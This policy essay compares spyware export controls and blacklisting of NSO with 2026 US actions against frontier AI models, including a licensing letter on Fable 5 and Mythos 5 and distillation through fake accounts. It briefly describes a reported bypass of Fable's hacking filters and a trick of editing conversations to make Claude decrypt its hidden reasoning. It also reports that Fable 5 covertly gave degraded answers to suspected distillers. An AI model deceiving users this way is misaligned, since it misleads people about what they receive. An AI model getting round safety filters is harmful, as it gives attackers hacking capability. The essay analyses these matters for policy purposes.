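The ties that keep a developer in one jurisdiction don't apply to a model once its weights are public. A regulator can fine the developer of an open-weight model or forbid its next release, but copies of the last one will keep running on other people's machines. Foreign rivals similarly limit what a regulator can achieve. A customer who loses access to an American model may be able to switch in an afternoon to a foreign one, such as Kimi K3, a new-generation model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Jurisdiction hopping is therefore a poor guide to what American developers will do, though a better one for their customers.

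### What the blacklisting did to NSO

On 3 November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on the Entity List, the first spyware vendors to appear there. American suppliers need a licence to export to them, which they can't expect to get. *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* (2022) describes the effect as a prohibition on exports from the United States to NSO. The listing does not stop Americans from buying a listed company's products or investing in it.

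NSO was in trouble before the listing. Investors had valued it at about $1 billion in 2019. By the summer of 2021, when Berkeley Research Group, a California consultancy, took over the fund that owned most of it, NSO had gone months without a new sale and risked missing its November payroll. Hulio suggested selling to customers the company had considered too risky. The consultancy refused, although it accepted that NSO had no other realistic way to stay in business.

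The Entity List did not start NSO's decline, but it removed two chances of recovery. NSO had hoped to sell to American police forces, by far the richest market still open to it, and the listing ended that hope. A month later, its creditors described it as insolvent. In 2022 L3Harris, a US defence contractor, held talks about buying NSO's technology. White House officials publicly condemned the idea after the press learned of it, and L3Harris, which depends on government contracts, reportedly dropped it. The list's direct ban on American goods may have mattered less than the signal it sent to anyone considering a rescue. NSO also faced lawsuits and very bad press in the same months, and nobody has separated their effects from those of the listing.

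The signal later weakened. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors led by Robert Simonds, a film producer, had bought control of it, reportedly for tens of millions of dollars. Candiru had taken money from an American firm, Integrity Partners, earlier that year. Graham and colleagues counted 31 US investors in the spyware market in their second edition, up from 11 in the first. They call this an enforcement gap, which is fair, because the government had cut off the vendors' supplies but left their access to American capital open.

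NSO's new executive chairman is David Friedman, who was ambassador to Israel in Donald Trump's first term. According to TechSpot, Friedman told the Wall Street Journal that the administration would consider NSO if the company could help keep Americans safer. TechSpot also reports that NSO spent $7.6 million on lobbying in Washington between 2020 and 2024. The company published a new transparency report in January 2026. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Access Now, told The Record that the report contained no evidence of how NSO enforces its rules.

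The campaign had not succeeded by mid-2026. In May, Congresswoman Summer Lee wrote to the Commerce Department to ask about NSO's ties to the administration. Lee (2026) recalled an earlier official warning that an American purchase would raise "serious counterintelligence and security concerns". The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) still described the company as blacklisted on 8 June. Nine days later, Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the government had not updated the Entity List since October, the longest gap in over a decade. Even if NSO were removed from the list, a separate 2023 executive order would still bar federal agencies from using spyware that threatens national security, though it doesn't bind city police departments.

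The owners who held NSO in 2019 lost nearly everything, but the firm survived under its own name and Pegasus stayed in use. Amnesty International found that someone had sent Pegasus links to two Serbian journalists in 2025, as TechSpot reports, and the Citizen Lab identified the hacking of the University of Belgrade's rector in 2026. The listing worked reasonably well as a punishment, but it has not yet taken the product off the market.

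### The label on Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government ordered federal agencies to stop using the systems of a much larger company, Anthropic. It also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's product from national security systems.

People use "blacklisting" for both the Entity List, which restricts what a foreign company can obtain from American suppliers, and the supply chain label, which restricts where an American company's product may be used. Under the label, Anthropic could still buy chips, rent servers, raise money and sell to anyone outside the defence sector. Treatment like NSO's would have cut it off from computing, which would be close to fatal for an AI developer.

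Anthropic still took the threat seriously. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March 2026 that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in sales that year, partly because nervous customers might drop Claude more widely than the label required. In April the company announced that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Any losses were too small to show against that growth. This is weak evidence about labels in general, since Anthropic was challenging this one in court from the start and demand for its models was growing very fast. NSO could barely pay its staff when it was blacklisted, so the two companies' financial health may explain what happened to them as much as the penalties do.

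DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the closer legal match for NSO, because the Entity List is for foreign parties. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Israel campaigned for NSO in the months after the 2021 listing but didn't get it reversed. China can retaliate in ways that Israel can't or wouldn't. Washington could blacklist NSO partly because doing so did little harm to US interests, which isn't true of blacklisting DeepSeek.

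### Firms that governments come to need

There is some evidence that a large company is easier to control than a small one. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's order in June 2026, even though that meant switching off two products. A court injunction bars NSO from ever targeting WhatsApp or its users, but in June 2026 Meta went back to court, alleging that NSO had done so again with malicious links. One company of each kind proves little. Still, one would expect this contrast, because Anthropic has a great deal to lose from open defiance and the government can easily locate it.

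Hulio's 2021 proposal supports the same conclusion. A penalty that pushes a small vendor towards bankruptcy also makes the worst customers more tempting. Anthropic could afford to reject the Pentagon's terms because it had many other buyers. But size alone doesn't guarantee that freedom, because frontier developers spend enormous sums and one in financial difficulty would be less able to refuse.

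But governments also need the large companies. By 2021 Israel had several firms offering much the same thing as NSO, some founded by former NSO employees, and according to the Financial Times the government seemed to have abandoned NSO for that reason. It could let NSO fail without losing the capability. There are only a few frontier developers, and the Defense Department was using Claude widely when the government moved against Anthropic, so the ban disrupted the government's own work.

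A developer can exploit this without doing anything sinister. NSO, with a few hundred staff, hired lobbyists and a former ambassador and kept its name, while smaller vendors changed theirs. Companies a hundred times its size will presumably lobby harder, and they can truthfully tell a minister that stopping their service would affect hospitals and tax offices.

The most severe penalties are therefore the least credible against a large developer. A government would struggle to keep one shut down for long, but it could ban the sale of one dangerous version, or service to one class of customer, for years. Fines also have to be larger for larger companies. A jury first awarded Meta $168 million against NSO, more than two-thirds of NSO's 2020 revenue, though a judge later cut the award to about $4 million. At its rate of sales in late 2025, OpenAI would have taken in $168 million in about three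 days.

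## Licensing sales and licensing access

Courts award damages after the harm is done, and the WhatsApp jury reached its verdict on NSO six years after the hacking. An export licence works in advance, because the seller must apply before the product leaves the country and an official can refuse. The main international agreement on such exports has listed spyware since 2013. The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 required a licence of this kind.

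### Four things a government can license

A government can license a sale, a customer, a release or the development of a product. A sale licence lets one seller deliver one product to one buyer, as when NSO supplies Pegasus to a police force. A customer licence controls what can be sent to a particular recipient. Once NSO was on the Entity List, an American firm needed permission to send it even ordinary software. A new medicine needs a release licence before it can reach the public, and a nuclear reactor needs a development licence before anyone can build it.

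If officials license releases instead of sales, they make one decision for each product rather than one for each buyer. But a refusal then affects everyone who would have used the product, not just one buyer.

Spyware rules cover sales and customers. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement applies only to transfers. It does not stop a firm in Milan from writing a phone-hacking tool or the Italian police from using one.

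### How a spyware export gets its licence

Wassenaar's members agree on a list of sensitive items by consensus, and each then controls those items through its own law. In 2013 they added systems that generate, command or deliver "intrusion software", meaning software built to get past a device's defences and take data from it or control it. The entry covers the vendor's equipment but not the intrusion software itself, so carrying an infected phone across a border does not count as exporting a listed item.

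Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), remark that "single-use" would describe these systems better than "dual-use", because only police and intelligence agencies have a use for them. For a vendor in the EU, a sale goes roughly like this:

1. The vendor compares its product with the technical description on the EU's list, which copies Wassenaar's.
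2. If the product matches, the vendor applies to its national authority, naming the buyer, the end user and the intended use.
3. Officials assess the risks, including the risk that the buyer will use the product for internal repression.
4. They refuse or approve, sometimes with conditions on who may use the product and how.
5. They share the decision with other EU governments.

A product that falls just short of the technical description needs no licence under the list. The EU tried to close this gap in 2021 with a catch-all rule, Article 5 of its dual-use regulation. A government can now require a licence for an unlisted surveillance tool that may be used for repression, and an exporter that learns of such a risk must report it. Bromley and Maletta found no report of a government or a company using either provision.

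The United States took much longer to apply the 2013 controls, adding them to its regulations only in 2021. When the Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, security companies and researchers objected that the wording also covered the tools they use to test their clients' defences. The department dropped the proposal, and US negotiators went back to Wassenaar and won exemptions for people who report flaws or respond to attacks.

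Israel, where NSO is based, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. It copies the Arrangement's control list into its own law, but Korzak describes its controls on intrusion software as less strict. Under a 2007 law, NSO needs one permit from the Defence Ministry to market Pegasus abroad and another to export it.

These permits have also served Israeli diplomacy. Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in the New York Times Magazine in 2022 that Mexico and Panama moved closer to Israel in UN votes after they obtained Pegasus. They also reported that sales to Arab governments helped Israel negotiate the Abraham Accords, its 2020 agreements with several of them. The votes may have shifted for other reasons too, but a ministry that can trade a licence for goodwill has a motive to approve sales that a regulator concerned only with abuse would refuse. It can also restrict sales to please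 an ally. A few weeks after the United States blacklisted NSO in November 2021, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the ministry had cut the number of countries open to Israeli cyber exporters from 102 to 37.

A licence is useful for bargaining when foreign governments badly want the product and one state can withhold it. The most capable American models may meet both conditions. In mid-June 2026, every foreign agency that wanted Mythos 5 needed the consent of Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. He was at the G7 summit in France that week, but there is no sign that he traded his consent for anything.

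### What the licences achieved

Bromley and Maletta collected the EU's figures for spyware and other surveillance tools. The middle columns below count licences granted, except in 2022, when the EU published only the number of applications.

| Year | Intrusion software | All listed surveillance tools | Refusals, all surveillance tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | 115 | Not available |
| 2016 | 25 | 139 | 17 |
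| 2017 | 16 | 192 | 34 |
| 2018 | 13 | 160 | Not available |
| 2019 | 8 | 44 | 81 |
| 2020 | 10 | 37 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 115 | 35 |
| 2022 | 20 applications | 288 applications | 37 |

In 2019, European officials refused nearly twice as many surveillance exports as they approved. The EU broke down the refusals by product only for 2017, when governments approved 16 exports of intrusion software and refused 13. For equipment that intercepts mobile phones, the largest category, they approved 168 and refused 20. Officials seem to have considered spyware more dangerous, but one year of data isn't enough to be sure, and several refusals may concern the same buyer.

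The figures are less useful for measuring abuse. Some of the intrusion-software licences may cover advanced tools for testing networks, and only 14 of the 27 member states supplied data for 2022. Licence counts also omit vendors that never applied. Nor does approval guarantee a careful buyer. The Greek government admitted in 2022 that it had licensed the export of Intellexa's Predator to Madagascar, according to a press report that Bromley and Maletta cite. Several EU governments used Pegasus without triggering any European export control.

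Korzak draws three lessons from this history. Officials who once balanced trade against security now also have to consider human rights and the needs of people who defend networks. Disputes over the controls held up international progress for years. The controls also have limited reach, because they cover a small part of the market, leave out important countries and depend on how strictly each member applies them. Korzak adds that vendors can easily move to avoid a licence, though the known cases are less clear-cut.

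Another complaint, made by Sheniak in *Bringing Technology Back into Spyware Regulations*, is that officials mostly permit or prohibit a sale when they should grade it. Sheniak's scale would combine the tool's technical reach, such as how much data it collects and how easily it might spread, with the buyer's institutions and record of misuse. Since a licence can already carry conditions, governments could try this without a new treaty.

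Spyware licensing gave officials a chance to refuse sales because the application named the buyer, the product had one purpose and the vendor had something to deliver. Licensing could not stop an approved buyer from using the tool against a journalist, and it did not restrict sales from countries with looser rules. Where an AI developer's business meets the same three conditions, licensing would plausibly have similar results, with some refusals and better records but continued abuse.

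### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could help choose those partners. The order said that nothing in the section on this framework authorised a mandatory licence for the development, publication, release or distribution of AI models. This limited only what officials could do under that section, and the Commerce Department kept its existing powers over exports.

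Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its deployment. Three days after the release, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick.

The directive to Anthropic was an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic's letter was far broader, requiring a licence to supply Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide" or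 to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own staff, except US citizens and permanent residents, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not restrict. Its other models stayed available.

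That weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restriction. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

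On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time allowing organisations on an attached list to use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5, which has the hacking filters that Mythos 5 lacks, stayed blocked. Releasing the version without filters first makes sense if officials were licensing customers, since they could check a short list of companies but not the public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that OpenAI, whose model had just gone through government reviews, had called that process unsustainable.

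Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic had also added the classifier that blocks the disputed technique. Commerce restored access by exempting customers and then cancelling the rule, so it never had to run the licensing system described in the first letter.

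### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency process and public notice that the act sets out for such controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one.

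The other power lets Commerce demand a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter went beyond those countries to cover foreigners everywhere, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

Both powers apply only if something counts as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes three things an AI company might export: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

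Weights, the model's trained parameters, fit export law best because sending them abroad is much like sending a blueprint abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models under export control but left out open-weight models, whose spread nobody can contain after publication. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and has not enforced it. A control on weights would not have reached Fable's customers anyway, because they never receive the weights.

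A model's answers can also be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make or use a controlled item. The Law Reform Institute asked public models from four US developers for technical data on weapons, without jailbreaks. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, every model produced information that would probably need a licence in at least one category. The institute did not check whether the designs would work. A control on answers would be very hard to comply with, because an expert may need hours to classify one piece of information, and the result depends on who receives it. Lutnick's letter avoided this problem by restricting the models rather than their answers.

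Fable's customers could send it questions and get answers, but they never saw the weights or the code. Treating this kind of access as an export was new. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies relied widely on those opinions, which were still on the department's website when the letter went out. Commerce also explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

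The government could reply that enough answers from a model amount to a copy of it. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to older software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but giving a foreigner in the United States that version is still not a deemed export. Because distillation takes so many questions, the government's argument also applies much better to a rival laboratory than to a Canadian paralegal.

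In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Its supporters evidently thought existing law was inadequate. If the bill becomes law, much of the legal objection to the June letter will disappear.

Spyware has the same gap. Bromley and Maletta report that some vendors appear to sell access to tools they run on their own servers, and governments have not settled how licensing applies to this service. The gap would be fairly easy to close for spyware, since a vendor with a few dozen customers knows who they are.

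Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded what the law allows, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to ask for an injunction. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so there was little left for a judge to cancel. Courts sometimes continue such cases if the government might repeat its action, but this one does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether remote access is an export.

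### The security case and the objections to it

The government's case rests on the filters that separate Fable from Mythos. If someone finds a way round them, a foreign intelligence officer with an ordinary account could use Mythos's hacking skill. Rozenshtein summarises the administration's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated such a bypass, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted much of the legal reasoning but accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis.

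Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the bypass was. According to the statement, the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule requiring recalls over narrow ones would stop all new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

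Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the government has not published its evidence. Kessler told Congress that the department had evaluated the risk and that its decision was not based on a phone call, but he gave no details. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order removed one source of a capability that was still sold elsewhere, but if Sacks was right, waiting for a public rule would have left a dangerous tool online for months.

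The order's scope is hard to defend, whatever the bypass could do. Fear of Chinese and Russian intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off Canadians. A Russian officer who can pose as a Canadian can also pose as an American, so the risk of impersonation is a weak reason to exclude them. The order also kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the models, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem.

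Some critics suspected the order was motivated by a grudge. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order in public, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But officials met Anthropic's engineers repeatedly and lifted the order within three weeks. That looks more like a security negotiation than an attempt to ruin the company, though the government may have had both motives.

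The letter was an effective way to put pressure on Anthropic, which produced a new filter and a set of commitments in 18 days. Other developers will have noticed, and Kessler encouraged them to. When asked what would make the next company cooperate with a voluntary framework, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they didn't. The executive order disclaims a mandatory licence for releases, but a developer that skips the voluntary review now has to consider what happened to Fable.

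### Sixty agencies and hundreds of millions of users

NSO said in 2021 that it had 60 customers. An official who spent one working day on each, checking the agency's record and its country's courts, could finish in about three months. The same official would need about sixteen months to check the 288 licence applications for surveillance tools that EU governments reported for 2022.

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If officials spent one minute reviewing each of 200 million users, barely enough time to look at a passport, the work would take about 3.3 million hours, or a year for roughly 1,900 officials. Licensing only businesses would still require a large staff. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in 2025, and spending a day on each would occupy nearly 1,400 officials for a year.

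Exempting Americans would still require someone to identify which users are American. An automatic check that was right 99% of the time would misclassify two million of the 200 million users. A company can also owe civil penalties for an unlicensed export even if the customer deceived it. Given that risk and a 90-minute deadline, the only safe way to comply was to switch off access for everyone.

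Export officials commonly reduce the number of licences they must issue by exempting whole classes of transactions. US rules already let companies send certain security tools to most countries without individual licences. A similar exemption could cover nearly all use of a chatbot and keep the licence requirement for only a few countries or kinds of buyer. But the provider would then have to identify the users who still need a licence, so most of the work would move from the licensing office to the company. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees this shift as part of a general trend that turns companies into gatekeepers, although their commercial interests may not match the public's.

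Licensing would work for some AI transactions much as it does for spyware. About 150 organisations could use Mythos before the June order, and one official could review them all in about eight months. A developer that wants to copy its weights to a data centre abroad has to send a file to a named recipient, so an official can refuse permission before the file leaves. A company that sells a hacking system built on a general model would probably have few customers too.

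Open-weight models have no customer list, so a government could license only their release. Existing export rules would not cover most of these models. According to a SIPRI briefing on AI, controls usually exempt public material and otherwise apply to software specially designed for a controlled item or to technology required for such an item. General-purpose models rarely fit either description.

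### Proposals and rules since June

China's commerce ministry proposed a different line on 16 October 2026, in draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Chinese developer would therefore need permission to install such a model on a server in Singapore, but not to let people in Singapore use it from a server in China. This is close to the position Commerce held before June. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

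The United States has not turned the June letter into a general rule. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but no later US rule appears to require an export licence for a model or for access to one. A rule that took effect on 19 November covers remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Officials can enforce this rule much more easily than one on chatbot users, because large data centres are few and hard to hide.

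In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes another kind of licensing, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures concern development and release, and spyware rules have no close equivalent.

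| Measure | What needs permission | Does a foreigner's use of a chatbot need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's letter, June 2026 (withdrawn) | Any foreign person's access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Yes |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Export of listed AI technologies, including deployment of restricted models abroad | No |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | Advanced chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies | No |
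| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | Risky training; stronger models would also face tests and a waiting period | No |

Amodei's approach would be easier to administer than licensing access, because there are only a few frontier developers and officials could examine a model once instead of each of its users. Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. The objection has some merit, since large developers can afford assessments that might ruin a small one. However, a rule limited to the most capable models would spare most small companies.

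Pre-release testing alone would not have prevented the June dispute. According to the person close to Anthropic, the government had already tested and approved Fable 5, and it learned of the bypass within days of the launch. An agency that licenses releases therefore also needs the power to suspend a model already in use. That power should come with published grounds for suspension and a stated way for the developer to get the model back online, neither of which Anthropic had on 12 June.

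## Knowing who the customer is

Officials can assess only the buyer named in a licence application. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council argued that AI policy depends too heavily on such names. It said that lists of restricted companies and countries stay the same while the companies reorganise, as spyware vendors did when one country tightened its rules. The think tank wants governments to track owners, staff, investors and resellers in addition to using export controls.

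Of the lessons people draw from spyware, the need to know who the customer is has the best evidence from AI. That evidence comes from two episodes in the spring and summer of 2026, which are less alike than the article suggests.

### Buying through Singapore

In early July, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of links to China's military. The sales were legal. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* explains that a unit registered in Singapore counts as a Singaporean business, so it can sign contracts that its parent in Hangzhou or Shenzhen can't.

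OpenAI said that nationality alone should not decide access. It blocks direct use from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can watch for misuse. Google said its terms in Singapore and Hong Kong forbid distillation, but conceded that users can easily get round geographical limits, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). Baidu declined to comment, and Tencent and Alibaba did not respond. Alibaba has separately asked a US court to take it off the Pentagon's list, calling its inclusion "arbitrary and capricious".

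This is hard to call a failed control, because no one had prohibited the sales. The 1260H list limits what the Defense Department buys but doesn't stop the listed companies from buying. OpenAI and Google also knew who their customers were.

A Singapore office is not in itself a sign of evasion either. Gunja Garg, who works with AI companies from China, Korea and Japan, says all of them use the city as a hub (quoted in Ang, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also opened labs there. A rule that treated every Singapore subsidiary as suspect would mostly catch companies doing ordinary business.

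Anthropic already has a stricter rule. It refuses to serve Chinese companies and the foreign firms they own, which closes the Singapore route on paper. But it admitted to the Financial Times that the ban was hard to enforce.

### Twenty-five thousand accounts

The second episode involved deception, if Anthropic's account is right. On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Reuters saw the letter and reported its contents in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The operators concentrated on software engineering and on multi-step tasks that a model carries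 out by itself, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could have that many, so a single account might not have looked odd.

Anthropic had described the method in February, when it accused three smaller Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a developer that cannot buy access goes to a commercial proxy service, which opens accounts in bulk, resells access to them, and replaces any that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation with other customers' unrelated requests. The prompts were harmless, and a typical one told Claude to act as a data analyst and show its full reasoning. Anthropic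 noticed the campaigns because variations on such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters and later had no comment on the letter. Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said distillation was a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". China's Ministry of Commerce answered a similar accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the Americans had no actual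 evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

Distillation is common, as Anthropic acknowledges, but the company complains that banned users got in through fake accounts. Anthropic also had reasons to publicise the accusation, since it was preparing to go public and was asking Washington to penalise distillers. However, OpenAI suspended Alibaba-linked users in the same month on the same suspicion, and in February Anthropic explained how it had matched request data to particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff. The allegation is probably broadly right, though the figures are Anthropic's own.

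Export law did not forbid any of this. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, points out that current controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Alibaba allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of service. So neither episode shows a government control failing. The second does show a company's own ban on Chinese customers failing badly, and there is little reason to think an official ban enforced by the same company would have done better.

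### Buyers who hide from the seller

Finding out who is behind an account is probably not a classic problem for the spyware industry, although the Atlantic Council describes it as one. NSO knew who its government customers were. In that industry, the party that hid was usually the seller, hiding from governments, whereas in the Alibaba case the buyer hid from the seller.

The reversal matters because the company that holds the customer records now wants enforcement. Developers have a commercial reason to catch distillers, who are building cheaper competitors. The US government has mostly left that work to the developers. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

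The companies' efforts have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed the November date for its next flagship model. An unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. A single unnamed source is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that AI controls are bound to fail as spyware controls did.

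One of those safeguards doesn't depend on knowing the customer. Anthropic encrypts the record of Claude's reasoning before sending it to businesses that connect their software to the model. Their software returns the record with each new message so that Claude can pick up where it left off. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it by editing the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the remedy, which is to check that the record comes back with the same conversation that produced it and return an error if it doesn't. On most models the check applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic sees the most abuse, but on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone.

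This also burdens honest developers. Many of them edit old messages to keep long conversations short, and they must now rewrite their software or pay more. An earlier safeguard drew a worse reaction. When Fable 5 came out in June, it gave altered answers, without telling users, to requests that looked like attempts to build a competing model. Researchers objected because they couldn't tell a full answer from a degraded one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff", and WinBuzzer (2026) reports that suspect requests now go visibly to an older model.

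A developer's zeal against distillers is weak evidence of how it would treat a customer who pays full price and harms somebody else. OpenAI and Google lost nothing by serving the Singapore subsidiaries unless those subsidiaries were copying their models. An agency that used a model to sort through dissidents' messages would be a good customer commercially, much as it would be for NSO.

### Resellers, people, money and allies

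The Atlantic Council makes four recommendations, and they don't all depend on the same condition.

The first proposal is for disclosure rules to cover the whole chain of AI resellers and business customers, including who ultimately owns them. This suits spyware because the chain is short. A broker who sells phone-hacking tools to ministries has few clients and no other line of work, so a register of brokers would burden hardly anyone else. The top of the AI chain is similar, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their cloud platforms, and three large companies are easy to regulate. There has still been a gap at this level. Liu and Osawa reported in *OpenAI's China Ban Doesn't Apply to Microsoft's Azure China* that Chinese businesses could get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud while OpenAI itself was shutting them out.

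The condition fails further down the chain, because any company that puts a chatbot in its app is passing on access to a model, and a two-person firm with a homework app can't investigate its customers' shareholders. Regulators could exempt small accounts, but a proxy network that keeps each account to 26 exchanges a day would qualify. Ownership disclosure would therefore work on the Singapore subsidiaries, which operated openly, but would do little about fake accounts. The think tank suggests starting from the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on a listed company to firms it owns at least half of. But that rule is based on the Entity List, and the three parent companies were on the Pentagon's list, so the rule alone would not have stopped the Singapore sales.

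Tracking individuals suits the spyware trade, which depends on a few people's expertise. For AI, the think tank would track officers, controlling owners and named beneficiaries of restricted firms, but buyers can easily replace such people, since anyone can open an account. Names helped Anthropic work out afterwards which laboratory was behind a campaign, but a list of directors would not have blocked it. Such a list would also produce false matches, mostly for customers with common Chinese names, who would then have to prove they were somebody else.

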